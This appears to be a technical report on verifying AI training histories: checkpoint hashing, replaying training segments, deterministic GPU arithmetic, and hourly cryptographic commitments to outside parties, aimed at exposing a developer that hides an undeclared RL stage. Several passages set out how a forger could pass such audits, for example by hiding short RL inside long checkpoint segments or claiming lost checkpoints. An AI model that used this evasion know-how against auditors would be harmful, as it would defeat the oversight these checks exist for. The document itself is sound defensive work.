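For the hypothetical 10,000-step fine-tuning run of a 70-billion-parameter model, saving a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps would take 9.8 terabytes, and saving one every 50 steps would take 196 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the larger set would cost about $3,900 a month. That is more than the training itself, which would cost $2,950 for about 1,475 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 an hour. A developer therefore has a good reason to delete most of its checkpoints, and an auditor shouldn't treat routine deletion as suspicious.

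Deleting full checkpoints, which include the optimizer state as well as the weights, makes it harder to test whether one checkpoint was trained from another. If the developer keeps only the weights, an auditor can still recalculate losses but can't restart the training exactly. A sensible schedule would keep full checkpoints from the start and end of every stage for years, and the ones in between until the auditor has chosen which parts to re-run. The developer can keep the hashes of every checkpoint indefinitely, since 200 of them take up only 6,400 bytes at 32 bytes each.

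### The Pythia-2.8B checkpoints

Pythia is a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, which released checkpoints from throughout their training. Most model sizes come in two versions. The standard version was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, and the "deduped" version was trained on a copy with duplicates removed.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used Pythia to study how models develop during training. Before the analysis, a program hashed the weights of every checkpoint and checked that no two checkpoints of the same model had the same hash. The standard Pythia-2.8B failed this check because files with different step labels contained identical weights. Xun notes that checking the files' sizes, or whether they loaded, would not have revealed the duplicates.

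W. Li's blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* traces five generations of the model on Hugging Face and finds different faults in three of them:

- In the third generation, every checkpoint of both versions is a copy of the final checkpoint from the earlier generations.
- In the fourth, all the standard checkpoints are the same.
- In the fifth, the single-file standard checkpoints have the fourth generation's fault. The copies split over several files match the deduped model at the same step.

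An auditor who checked only that hashes differ within one history would miss the last of these faults, because the split files change from step to step. To find it, the auditor would have to compare those files with the deduped model's, so the search for duplicates should cover the developer's whole archive.

Comparing hashes also doesn't reveal near-copies. The repeated checkpoint in the fourth generation is almost the same as the final deduped one, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction). The standard and deduped models of an earlier generation have a similarity of only about 0.45. A developer could disguise a copied checkpoint by changing a single weight, which would give it a new hash, so an auditor with access to the weights should measure similarity too.

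The deduped model has a separate problem that comparing weight files would not reveal. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that strongly suggest pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the standard Pile, contrary to its documentation. The paper's test relies on models' tendency to remember later training examples slightly better. It correlates the probability the model gives each example with the example's place in the training order. If the model had been unrelated to the standard Pile's training order, a correlation this strong would have had a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

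Li then repeated the early training from the published starting checkpoint, using each dataset in turn. The standard Pile consistently gave weights closer to the published ones. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 with the standard data and 2.63 with the deduped data. A 70-million-parameter control model showed the opposite pattern, as expected from its documentation. Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive" because none of the reruns matched the original exactly. A data-order hash would have exposed the error at the time if the program had calculated it from the batches it actually used rather than from the dataset's name.

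Neither Xun nor Li suggests that anyone meant to deceive, and Li reports that EleutherAI is fixing the files.

The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues can also check whether a model was derived from a claimed base model. It linked more than 40 fine-tuned models to their base models, with p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. An auditor could use it if a developer denied that its model came from a particular base. The test requires the order of the base model's training data, and it doesn't show what kind of training came afterwards.

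### How complete the public histories are

Pythia's training history is unusually complete. The model card on Hugging Face describes 143 checkpoints for each model, one every 2.1 billion tokens. Van der Wal and six colleagues (2025) added 45 training runs of smaller Pythia models with about 7,000 checkpoints, or roughly 155 per run. The order of the training data is also public, which made the memory test possible.

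Pythia's usual spacing of 1,000 steps between checkpoints was too coarse for one study of how a model learned a grammatical task. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 describes retraining the model with a checkpoint every 50 steps. Spacing matters even more to an auditor looking for RL. The coding-agent run in *FC-SWE* took 84 steps, so a run of that length could fit between two Pythia checkpoints.

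Step labels can also be misleading. According to the web page *Pythia*, three of the early models used batches twice the usual size, so EleutherAI doubled their step numbers to make the models comparable. For those models, a checkpoint labelled "step1000" comes from the optimizer's 500th step, and an auditor who compared the two numbers would find a mismatch with an innocent cause.

OLMo 2, another open family, also includes intermediate checkpoints. Three of them come from training on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders, so its lineage has branches. Kuditipudi and colleagues thank two people for helping reconstruct the OLMo training data, which suggests that a public dataset may not be enough to recover the exact order. Both projects are most useful as examples of pretraining records, but a developer's declaration about agentic RL depends on what happened after pretraining.

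### Tools that record lineage

Many developers already record some lineage in their experiment trackers. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) points out that trackers such as Weights & Biases generally don't authenticate this information. It also describes EQTY Lineage Explorer, which links datasets, checkpoints and settings but relies mainly on manual entries.

Tools that sign lineage records come mostly from software security. SLSA is a specification for describing how a system built software, including the builder, the settings and the inputs. Google (2023) proposed using it for model training, which makes fine-tuning a build with the parent model as one of its inputs. in-toto is a more general framework for signed statements about individual steps. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, it can also check that the expected parties carried out the steps in the expected order,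 which is close to enforcing the continuity rule.

OpenSSF Model Signing, first released in April 2025, hashes and signs a model's files. NVIDIA uses it for models on its hub, and Kaggle's software creates a signature when someone uploads a model. The signature shows whether the files have changed since signing, but it doesn't identify the parent model they were derived from. In July 2026, Maruseac told OpenSSF that version 2 would combine several signed statements in one file, including statements that one model was made by quantising another. The group had considered putting each statement on its own line, but someone could then delete a line. If every statement included a parent hash, deleting the statement for an RL stage would leave the next stage with a missing parent.

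CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for listing a product's components, now cover models and datasets. Sharif objects that the formats describe lineage without cryptographic proof. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that labels each detail in such a list as declared, inferred or unresolved. Those labels would help an auditor separate what the tool detected from what the developer reported.

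*Atlas* comes closest to a full lineage. Each signed record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the records form a hash chain in which one entry can follow several others, which allows for merges. The prototype tracked the fine-tuning of two small models and added less than 8% to the training time in preliminary tests. It signed records with keys held in protected processors, but support for GPUs was still limited.

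| Tool | Identifies the parent | Describes the training | Signs the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment trackers | If the engineer logs it | Yes | Usually not |
| OpenSSF Model Signing 1.1 | No | No | Yes |
| SLSA | If the build system lists it as an input | Through the build settings | Yes |
| CycloneDX and SPDX | If the developer lists it | In part | Not by default |
| Atlas | Yes, by the hash of its record | Yes | Yes |
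| Sharif's draft | Only for quantised models | Data and a run number | Yes |

Sharif's draft was one person's proposal to an internet standards body and expired on 2 October 2026. It links the training data directly to the finished weights, with no separate record for fine-tuning or RL, so a developer could add an RL stage before signing the weights without leaving a gap in the chain.

Developers could record lineage in an existing format. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes putting training claims into in-toto statements and tying each one to the hash of the model it describes. These statements could also hold all six entries for an edge, and the training program could write one whenever it saves a checkpoint.

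## Re-running parts of a training run to test its checkpoints

A lineage record may list one checkpoint as the result of fine-tuning another on certain data. An auditor can test this by re-running the training between them. *SciCheck* relied mainly on this method, but applied it only to tiny networks. With a large model, the test depends heavily on how closely the auditor's GPUs can reproduce the developer's arithmetic.

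### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed the test in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for disputes over who owns a model. A thief has the final weights but not the checkpoints that led to them, so the real owner can settle the dispute by producing checkpoints that someone else can recompute.

The owner saves the weights every k steps. For each step, the owner also records the settings, which training examples the program used and a hash of those examples. The verifier restarts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and accepts the segment if the result is within a set tolerance of the owner's next checkpoint.

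Jia and colleagues tried this on image classifiers. The table gives their results for ResNet-20, a small network they trained for 78,000 steps. Each distance is a fraction of the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights.

| What the verifier repeated | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, each from the owner's saved weights | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
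| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic settings | 0.569 |

Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights, data and settings gave a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. Small numerical differences add up over thousands of steps, so the verifier has to restart from a saved checkpoint before they grow too large. Deterministic settings roughly halved the reproduction error for this network but lowered its accuracy by more than a percentage point. They didn't help a larger network, ResNet-50.

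The owner also has to show where the first checkpoint came from. If the owner says its weights are random, the verifier can test whether each layer's weights fit the claimed random distribution. ResNet-20's weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps, when the model was still barely better than guessing. If the run started from an existing model, the owner also has to prove how that model was trained.

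To save compute, the verifier checks only the segments in which the weights moved most, because Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see there. An auditor looking for hidden RL should not use this rule, because RL can move the weights much less than fine-tuning does.

### What the tolerance lets through

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the error relative to the distance the weights moved in the segment. Call the starting checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, the developer's next checkpoint Wᵢ and the auditor's own result Ŵᵢ. The normalised reproduction error is:

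e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) ]

The double bars mean the length of the difference between two sets of weights. If the two checkpoints match exactly, e is 0. If both are 10 units from the start and 0.5 units from each other, e is 0.05. The largest possible value of e is 2, when the two checkpoints moved in opposite directions from the start.

The segment passes if e is below a tolerance ε. A small ε will fail honest developers whose hardware added ordinary noise, while a large one will pass checkpoints that the declared training didn't produce.

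Widely spaced checkpoints can also let a short RL stage go undetected. Suppose a developer hides the 250-step RL stage from the lineage example, which could move each weight by at most about 0.00025, inside an ordinary fine-tuning segment with a learning rate of 0.00001. If the segment is 50 steps long, it could move each weight by 0.0005, so the RL might produce an error of around 0.5, which a tolerance of 0.05 would catch. If the segment is 1,000 steps long, it could move each weight by 0.01, so the same RL might produce an error of only 0.025 and pass. These figures compare upper limits, and real movements would be smaller.

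Several papers have since shown ways to pass the proof-of-learning check without honest training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, attribute this to hardware noise, because the verifier must tolerate the errors it causes in honest runs and a forger can exploit that tolerance. A pass within the tolerance is therefore evidence of honest training but not proof.

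Jia and colleagues also set out to stop only forgers who use less computing than the original training took. That suits ownership disputes, because a thief gains little by using more. But a developer hiding agentic RL may be willing to produce a forgery even if it takes more computing than the fine-tuning the developer claims to have done.

### One transcript for one set of weights

Choi and colleagues wanted a check that no forger with a feasible amount of computing could defeat. They set two conditions for it, uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means that a developer can't find a second dataset that would have produced the same final weights through honest training. Faithfulness means that an auditor can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced.

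For uniqueness, they take away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. A public formula derives both from a random seed, which itself comes from the dataset:

s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r )

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer can change to run several experiments. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, which reshuffles all the examples. Until the whole dataset is final, the developer doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches each example, so it can't design false examples to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen step. Committing to the seed before training would also fix the value of r.

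The method has no mathematical proof of security, and Choi and colleagues call it an opening proposal. Because a fine-tuning run starts from an existing model, the formula would fix only the data order.

### The memorisation test

Re-running segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test of faithfulness that could cover every checkpoint. They used the fact that a model fits the data it has just seen unusually well. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as:

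M(d, W) = (average loss of W on held-out examples) − (loss of W on d)

If a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.10 on held-out text and 3.04 on a training document, M is 3.10 − 3.04 = 0.06. One document could have a high M because it is easy to predict, so the auditor averages M over many documents. The auditor also looks at the rise in M from one checkpoint to the next, M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁), which should be largest for the data used in training between those two checkpoints.

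Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint straight after that segment and then faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models, but it seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

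They then simulated several kinds of false transcript. In one, the checkpoints switched halfway from one GPT-2 run to another. The weights jumped at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data used before it. In another, averages of two real checkpoints replaced the missing ones. Their validation loss looked normal, but they lacked the usual peak.

A variant of the test estimates how much of the declared data the developer skipped. It sets a threshold so that a tenth of the held-out examples show a smaller rise in memorisation. Far fewer of the examples the model trained on should fall below that threshold. If 4% of the declared examples do, the developer skipped at most about 0.04/0.10, or 40%, of them. In GPT-2 tests with omissions of 5%, 50% and 95%, the estimate distinguished even small omissions from honest training.

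Testing 1% of the data in this way takes as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, assuming that running a model takes a third as much compute as training it. For the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning run that needed 1,475 GPU-hours, that would be about 19 GPU-hours. Re-running any segments would take additional compute.

The memorisation test can't detect extra training on data that the auditor has never seen, such as hidden agentic RL. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to single segments of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more in the form of computer code. The test detected neither addition, but re-running the affected segments exposed both, as did plotting how far the weights moved in each segment. Choi and colleagues concede that these checks would miss a modest addition in only a few segments.

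Srivastava and colleagues also question whether models always overfit to recent data in this way. The main experiments used pretraining runs that went through the data about once. A fine-tuning run that repeats a small dataset several times might need a different version of the test.

### Why repeated runs differ

A computer stores fractional numbers, and very large ones, with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. But if the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, it has to round the exact answer, −65,503, to −65,504 because the format can't represent it. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

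A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) finds that the exact bits of the answer depend mainly on the order in which the GPU combines the threads' results.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, distinguishes two causes of changes in the order of additions, which look alike from outside. Software may choose a different order for a different batch size or library version, which an auditor can reproduce if the developer recorded those details. Threads may also add to a shared total as each one finishes (atomic addition). The order then depends on tiny differences in timing, and nobody can reproduce it from the usual records.

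Cankaya ran language models on rented GPUs without special settings. The outputs were bit-for-bit identical when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. The only randomness came from atomic additions in routines for certain compressed models. These tests covered models generating or reading text. Training is harder to reproduce exactly because atomic additions are a common source of variation in it, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

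Different kinds of GPU can also give different results for the same calculation. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

### Logging the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the developer log which way its GPU rounded. The developer and the auditor both calculate at higher precision than they need and round the result after each layer of the network. This removes most of the differences between their GPUs, except where two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. In decimal, for example, the developer's GPU might calculate 2.4999 and the auditor's 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. If the developer has logged "down" for that value, the auditor rounds down too and both continue from 2.

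Re-running the training reproduced the weights exactly on three types of GPU, both when training ResNet-50 from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2. The trainer and the auditor could therefore compare hashes of the weights instead of measuring the distance between them. If the final hashes don't match, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the two runs differ. With 1,024 checkpoints, that takes about ten comparisons.

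The prototype slowed the developer's training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. Storage is a bigger problem, because the compressed log for GPT-2 took at least 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. At that rate, a 5-billion-token run would produce about 176 terabytes of rounding logs, even for this small model. The auditor used almost none of the log, only about 20 to 25 corrections per step at the standard rounding, but nobody yet knows how to predict which corrections will be needed. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many GPUs to future work.

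*Hawkeye* tries to remove the need for a rounding log. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips add and round inside a matrix multiplication, then reproduced those operations on an ordinary processor. The results matched the chips' exactly in every test, and the auditor needs to know only which GPU the developer used. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training but not all of it, so this is not yet a replay of a full run.

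### Whether large runs can now replay exactly

Some training runs can now be repeated exactly, although in 2023 Choi and colleagues treated hardware noise as unavoidable and wrote that no two runs end with exactly the same weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning that a customer pays someone else to do, replayed all 2,100 of the steps it evaluated bit for bit, on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Its deterministic arithmetic changed the models' accuracy by at most 0.011 percentage points compared with normal training. In a small supplementary test, the verifier rejected all four forged records and accepted all five honest ones, but nine records are too few to estimate a detection rate.

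Ordinary data-loading software can also prevent an exact replay, because it may change the order of the data when the number of GPUs changes. The training run in *OPEN-1B* (2026) avoids this by defining a single data order that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. An auditor can then use one device to repeat a training step that originally ran on the whole cluster.

Some evidence suggests that commercial developers are also adopting deterministic training, mostly for their own reasons. *DASH* (2026) describes it as an increasingly standard practice in industry because it helps engineers find the cause of a failed run. DeepSeek says it built deterministic routines for pretraining, later training and everyday use with minimal loss of speed. An outsider would have to re-run some of DeepSeek's training to confirm this.

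Others report larger slowdowns. According to *DASH*, making one common attention routine deterministic can cut its throughput by up to 37.9%, although better scheduling recovers part of this. Estimates for running finished models vary widely, even for the same software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a 2025 method from Thinking Machines Lab caused a slowdown of about 61.5% in its first version and 34% after another team improved it, while Cankaya gives about 20% for the first version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* still calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem".

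Turning on a deterministic setting may not be enough to make results repeatable. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reran a language model on NVIDIA's GH200 and got identical results at only 30% of positions in the text. PyTorch's deterministic mode made no difference. The cause was an attention routine in one of NVIDIA's libraries, and with that routine switched off, every position matched. A developer could honestly believe its training was repeatable until an audit showed otherwise.

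The evidence suggests that a developer who plans for it can make a fine-tuning run of moderate size replay exactly on the same kind of GPU. I would not assume this for the largest runs, where the main evidence is developers' own accounts, or for old runs whose engineers never recorded the necessary details. Auditors of those runs still need to set a tolerance for differences between the replayed and original checkpoints. A rule for future runs could require the developer to replay a few steps successfully before the main training begins, so that it would have little excuse for a later mismatch.

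Exact replay would help most with the hidden RL stage in the earlier example. Because it allows no mismatch, even a small RL update would make the hashes differ, however long the segment. The developer could also delete most of its intermediate checkpoints, because the auditor can recreate them from the first one and compare hashes.

The auditor still has to re-run the right segment, and a small random sample would probably miss RL hidden in just one segment. For fine-tuning, it may be better to repeat the whole run, since the earlier estimate of $2,950 for the hypothetical run is not much for an audit of a major model. Repeating a whole pretraining run is far too expensive, so the auditor has to sample segments.

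A mismatch should also be explained before anyone treats it as cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, says that a failed hash could come from deliberate evasion, a random hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. It recommends that both sides test the system for false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate a failure. Repeating the replay on a second machine can rule out a temporary fault in the auditor's hardware, but a fault in the developer's original run could still have caused the mismatch.

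### Replaying reinforcement learning

A developer that declares that it used only single-turn RL would have to let an auditor replay that training, which requires more than the usual records. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to RL because the data isn't known in advance. If the developer saved every rollout and its score, the auditor can repeat the weight updates much as in fine-tuning. To check that the model really wrote those rollouts, the auditor also needs the random seeds and batch sizes used to generate them and, for an agent, the initial state of the environment and everything the tools returned. Checking the scores requires the exact version of the reward function or reward model. RL programs often use one piece of software to generate text and another to train, and *Detent* (2026) notes that the two assign different probabilities to the same token. It lists several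 recent systems that make the two match bit for bit, and SGLang's developers have worked with the slime project on fully reproducible RL training. Even with such a system, a command an agent used to fetch a live web page may return something different a month later, so the log has to contain the page.

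## Sending commitments to outside parties during a run

Re-running a segment is a weaker test if the developer could have rebuilt the checkpoints after learning which segment the auditor wanted. The developer can rule this out by sending hashes of its records to an outsider during the run. Nobody can then change those records unnoticed, so a forger has to invent the false history while the real training is under way.

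A hash sent for this purpose is a commitment, which the developer opens by handing over the record for the auditor to check. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) say in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a commitment should be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the record, and binding, so that the developer can't later open it to a different record.

A trainer that commits to its checkpoints during the run has much less time to fake them than one that commits at the end. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that someone else carries out, the trainer publishes its hashes after the last step but before anyone picks the intervals to audit. The trainer can't swap checkpoints once it knows which intervals were picked, but it has had the whole run to fake them.

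### The protocol

1. Before the first step, the developer commits to a plan. The plan covers the starting weights, configuration, code, data and random seed. For RL, where the training data doesn't exist yet, it covers the prompts, environments and reward function.
2. At fixed intervals, the developer sends a message with the log's Merkle root, the number of entries so far, the hash of the newest checkpoint and the hash of the previous message.
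3. After each message, a public random number decides whether the developer must open that interval.
4. If it must, the developer keeps the checkpoints at both ends and the records between them, so that the auditor can re-run the interval. Otherwise it may delete the checkpoints once no selected interval needs them.
5. At the end, the developer commits to the final weights, and the auditor compares their hash with that of the deployed model.

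*SciCheck* describes nearly the same sequence, with one message per epoch and checkpoints drawn using the hash of the next block in a blockchain. In its tests, deleting the checkpoints that weren't drawn cut peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

The random number can also come from a beacon, a service that publishes a fresh one on a fixed schedule. One rule is to hash the beacon's number together with the message and open the interval if the result falls in the lowest 4% of possible values. The beacon must publish the number after the message is sent. If the choice depended on the message alone, a developer could make trivial changes to the message until the rule did not select a false interval.

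A separate draw for each interval also fixes a weakness in *SciCheck*'s main design, where a developer who has seen the last of a fixed number of draws can safely fabricate everything after it. *SciCheck* suggests this change but doesn't test it.

If the auditor selects an interval that a forger has falsified, the forger may claim that a disk failed and the checkpoint is gone. The auditor should therefore count any selected interval that the developer doesn't open as a failed one, perhaps with an allowance, fixed in advance, for one or two real accidents. When engineers change settings during a run, often for good reasons, they can commit to a dated amendment before the change takes effect.

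### A schedule for 30 days

Suppose a run lasts 30 days and the developer sends a message every hour.

| Part of the message | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Message number, number of log entries, and time | 24 |
| Root of the log | 32 |
| Hash of the newest checkpoint | 32 |
| Hash of the previous message | 32 |
| Signature | 64 |
| Total | 184 |

The developer sends 722 messages: one to open the run, 720 during it and one to close it. Together they take up about 133 kilobytes, which is less than most phone photographs.

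The developer can change an entry written just after one message for almost an hour, until the next message goes out, and can change the average entry for 30 minutes. Without the messages, the developer could rewrite the first day's log on the thirtieth day, or a year later. An agent's rollouts can be changed for longer, because the program hashes a transcript only when the rollout ends. If a rollout takes an hour, the developer could change its first lines for nearly two hours.

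Sending a message every ten minutes instead of every hour would shorten the window and raise the total to only 795 kilobytes. Saving and hashing the checkpoints takes more work. A full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is 980 gigabytes. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that a powerful machine hashed a one-terabyte file in 800 seconds but took 4,151 seconds to save it, more than the hour between messages on the hourly schedule.

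If a cluster divides this work among 32 machines, each saving its own 31 gigabytes at the same disk speed, saving takes about two minutes. Hashing adds little time, since Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 30-gigabyte model in about one second.

Keeping every hourly checkpoint would take 706 terabytes and cost about $14,000 a month at the storage price assumed earlier. If each hour has a 4% chance of selection, the draw picks about 29 of the 720 hours. Keeping two checkpoints for each of those hours would take at most 57 terabytes and cost about $1,100 a month. Re-running them would take 4% of the original run's computing.

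If a tenth of the hours are false, the chance that the draw misses all 72 is 0.96⁷², or about 5%. A single false hour has a 96% chance of going undetected, so this schedule is poor protection against a short RL stage hidden inside a long run. To detect one reliably, the auditor would need to replay a larger share of the hours exactly or have some reason to suspect a particular hour.

### Salts and what the messages reveal

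A plain hash of a short record, such as "responses per prompt: 8", isn't hiding, because a competitor could find the number by guessing. As with logged passwords, the remedy is to hash a long random number, called a salt, together with the record:

C = H(salt, record)

The developer hands over the salt when it opens the commitment. Using a different salt for each record lets it open one line of a configuration file without exposing the others. But a developer who loses the salt can't open the commitment, and a dishonest one might lose it deliberately. If a lawyer or escrow agent held a sealed copy, the developer couldn't use a lost salt as an excuse.

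Salting doesn't hide when the messages arrive, so a competitor who watched them could learn when a run started, how long it lasted and how often it crashed. A company could avoid this by sending one message every hour that covers all its runs, whether or not anything is training. The root of each run's log would become one entry in a larger Merkle tree, and only the auditor would learn how many entries it had.

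Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using a more elaborate commitment, a zero-knowledge set, for training data. It would let a developer prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the committed data without revealing anything about the other documents. An auditor with a transcript from a known agent could use this to check whether the developer had fine-tuned on it. The check would find only exact matches, so changing one character in the transcript would defeat it.

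### Gaps and deletions

If message 311 arrives on time and nothing follows for six hours, the recipient knows the same day that something has gone wrong, though not what. A crash should leave other traces, such as a failed machine in the scheduler's list and a new entry when the run resumes. If only the network failed, the logging program can keep computing hourly roots and send all six when the connection returns. The recipient's clock will show that they arrived late, so the auditor should assume those records could have been rewritten for up to six hours instead of one.

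Later deletions are easier to locate. If someone removes entries recorded in hour 200, the surviving log can still reproduce the roots sent in the first 199 hours, but not the root from hour 200. The auditor can tell where the deletion begins and, from the entry counts in the messages, how many entries are missing. If someone deletes the whole last week of the log, the recipient still has the 168 hourly messages from that week.

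Honest runs will have gaps too. If messages are sent hourly and one in 200 fails to arrive, a 30-day run will be missing three or four. Punishing every gap would be unfair, but ignoring gaps would let a forger fake a network failure to gain time. Automatically opening the intervals on either side of each gap would make that tactic riskier.

### Choosing a recipient

The simplest recipient is a timestamp authority. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the developer sends the authority a hash of a record and receives a signed token containing the hash and the time. The token shows that the record existed by then, but not that it was the only one. A developer could collect tokens for two conflicting logs and later discard one set.

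A transparency log makes that harder because it is public and append-only. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace the idea to the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Certificate Transparency, created in response, puts issued certificates in public logs. This doesn't prevent false certificates, but it lets a website's owner spot one they never requested.

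Sigstore applies the same idea to software. A developer signs in with an ordinary account, such as a Google account, and receives a certificate that may last only ten minutes. The developer then signs the hash of its software and submits the signature to Sigstore's public log, Rekor, which returns an inclusion proof. If an AI developer sent its training commitments to such a log, anyone could see whether it had submitted a second set under the same account. A rule would have to name the account in advance, because the developer could open another in minutes and submit a second set from there.

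The log's operator could still show different versions to different people, as a developer could with its own log. Independent witnesses prevent this. Each witness stores the last root it received and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If auditors accept only roots signed by three of four witnesses, the operator could get two conflicting versions accepted only if at least two witnesses signed both.

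| Recipient | Whether a second log would show | Who would notice a gap | What a dishonest recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | No | The auditor, afterwards | Backdate a token |
| Transparency log | Yes, under the same account | Anyone who watches the log | Show people different versions |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Yes, under the same account | Anyone who watches the log | Little, unless several witnesses collude |
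| Public blockchain | Yes, under the same account | Anyone who watches the chain | Little, because no single party runs it |
| Regulator | Yes, if the developer sends both | The regulator, the same day | Accept a late or replaced hash |
| Embedded evaluator | Perhaps, if the evaluator can look for it | The evaluator, the same day | Accept a late or replaced hash |

A blockchain's timestamps can be too imprecise for an hourly schedule. Bitcoin, for example, accepts block times up to two hours ahead of the network's clock. A regulator can demand an explanation as soon as a message is late, but it offers little protection if it answers to the same state as the developer. Sending each message to both a witnessed log and a regulator would take almost no extra effort and would cover most of the weaknesses in the table.

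### Model signing and a vendor's plugin

The closing commitment can also serve as a signature on the released model. Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote a library that signs models through Sigstore. Signing adds about half a second to the time needed for hashing. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that it is the version everyone else received and, if the developer followed the protocol, the final model from the committed run. Voluntary use may be low, since earlier research cited in the paper found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing feature.

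Signing only at release does not cover the training. ar.io's plugin for the experiment tracker MLflow has a similar limit because the engineer adds a single call to it near the end of the training script. The plugin hashes the model and the run's record, signs a summary of a few hundred bytes and stores the summary on Arweave, a blockchain-based storage network. This description comes from *Training Provenance*, which is ar.io's product documentation, not an independent test.

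This would expose edits made to the MLflow record the following month, but not edits made on the last day of training, because in ar.io's example the company sends nothing out before then. Arweave also holds only the summary, so if a developer deleted the full record from MLflow, an outsider would have a hash and nothing to compare it with.

If the upload fails, the training run still succeeds and the plugin marks it "signed". This label means that no outsider holds the hash, but an auditor could easily read it as a stronger guarantee. The plugin also creates a new signing identity if the engineer hasn't supplied one, so the auditor needs to know beforehand which identity belongs to the developer.

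### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator working inside the company could receive each message and compare it with the log the same day. This became a practical possibility on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called in an essay for such evaluators at every leading developer. They would have "employee-like access", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express opinion piece about the essay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge.

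The terms that followed are narrower, but they include training records. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four research organisations. One of the four, METR, will assess misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, with access to samples of checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that another, Apollo Research, will receive the results of RL runs, including rewards, and may query intermediate checkpoints.

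OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, except for user data, legal matters and model architecture. The architecture is part of a run's configuration, so METR might be unable to check that part of a committed plan.

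These accounts describe what evaluators may read, not a duty on developers to send them hashes during a run. A salted hash discloses no trade secrets, so the usual grounds for withholding a record don't apply to its hash. An evaluator who may not read a set of rollouts could still hold a commitment to them, and years later a court could order the developer to reveal the rollouts and the salt so that the commitment can be checked.

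If an evaluator receives hashes of a run's records only after the run has finished, they can reveal only later changes. For example, if METR received hashes of a finished RL run's records in November, they would not show whether anyone had altered the records in October. The engagements are also short. Apollo's lasts four months, so someone else would have to receive the commitments after the team leaves.

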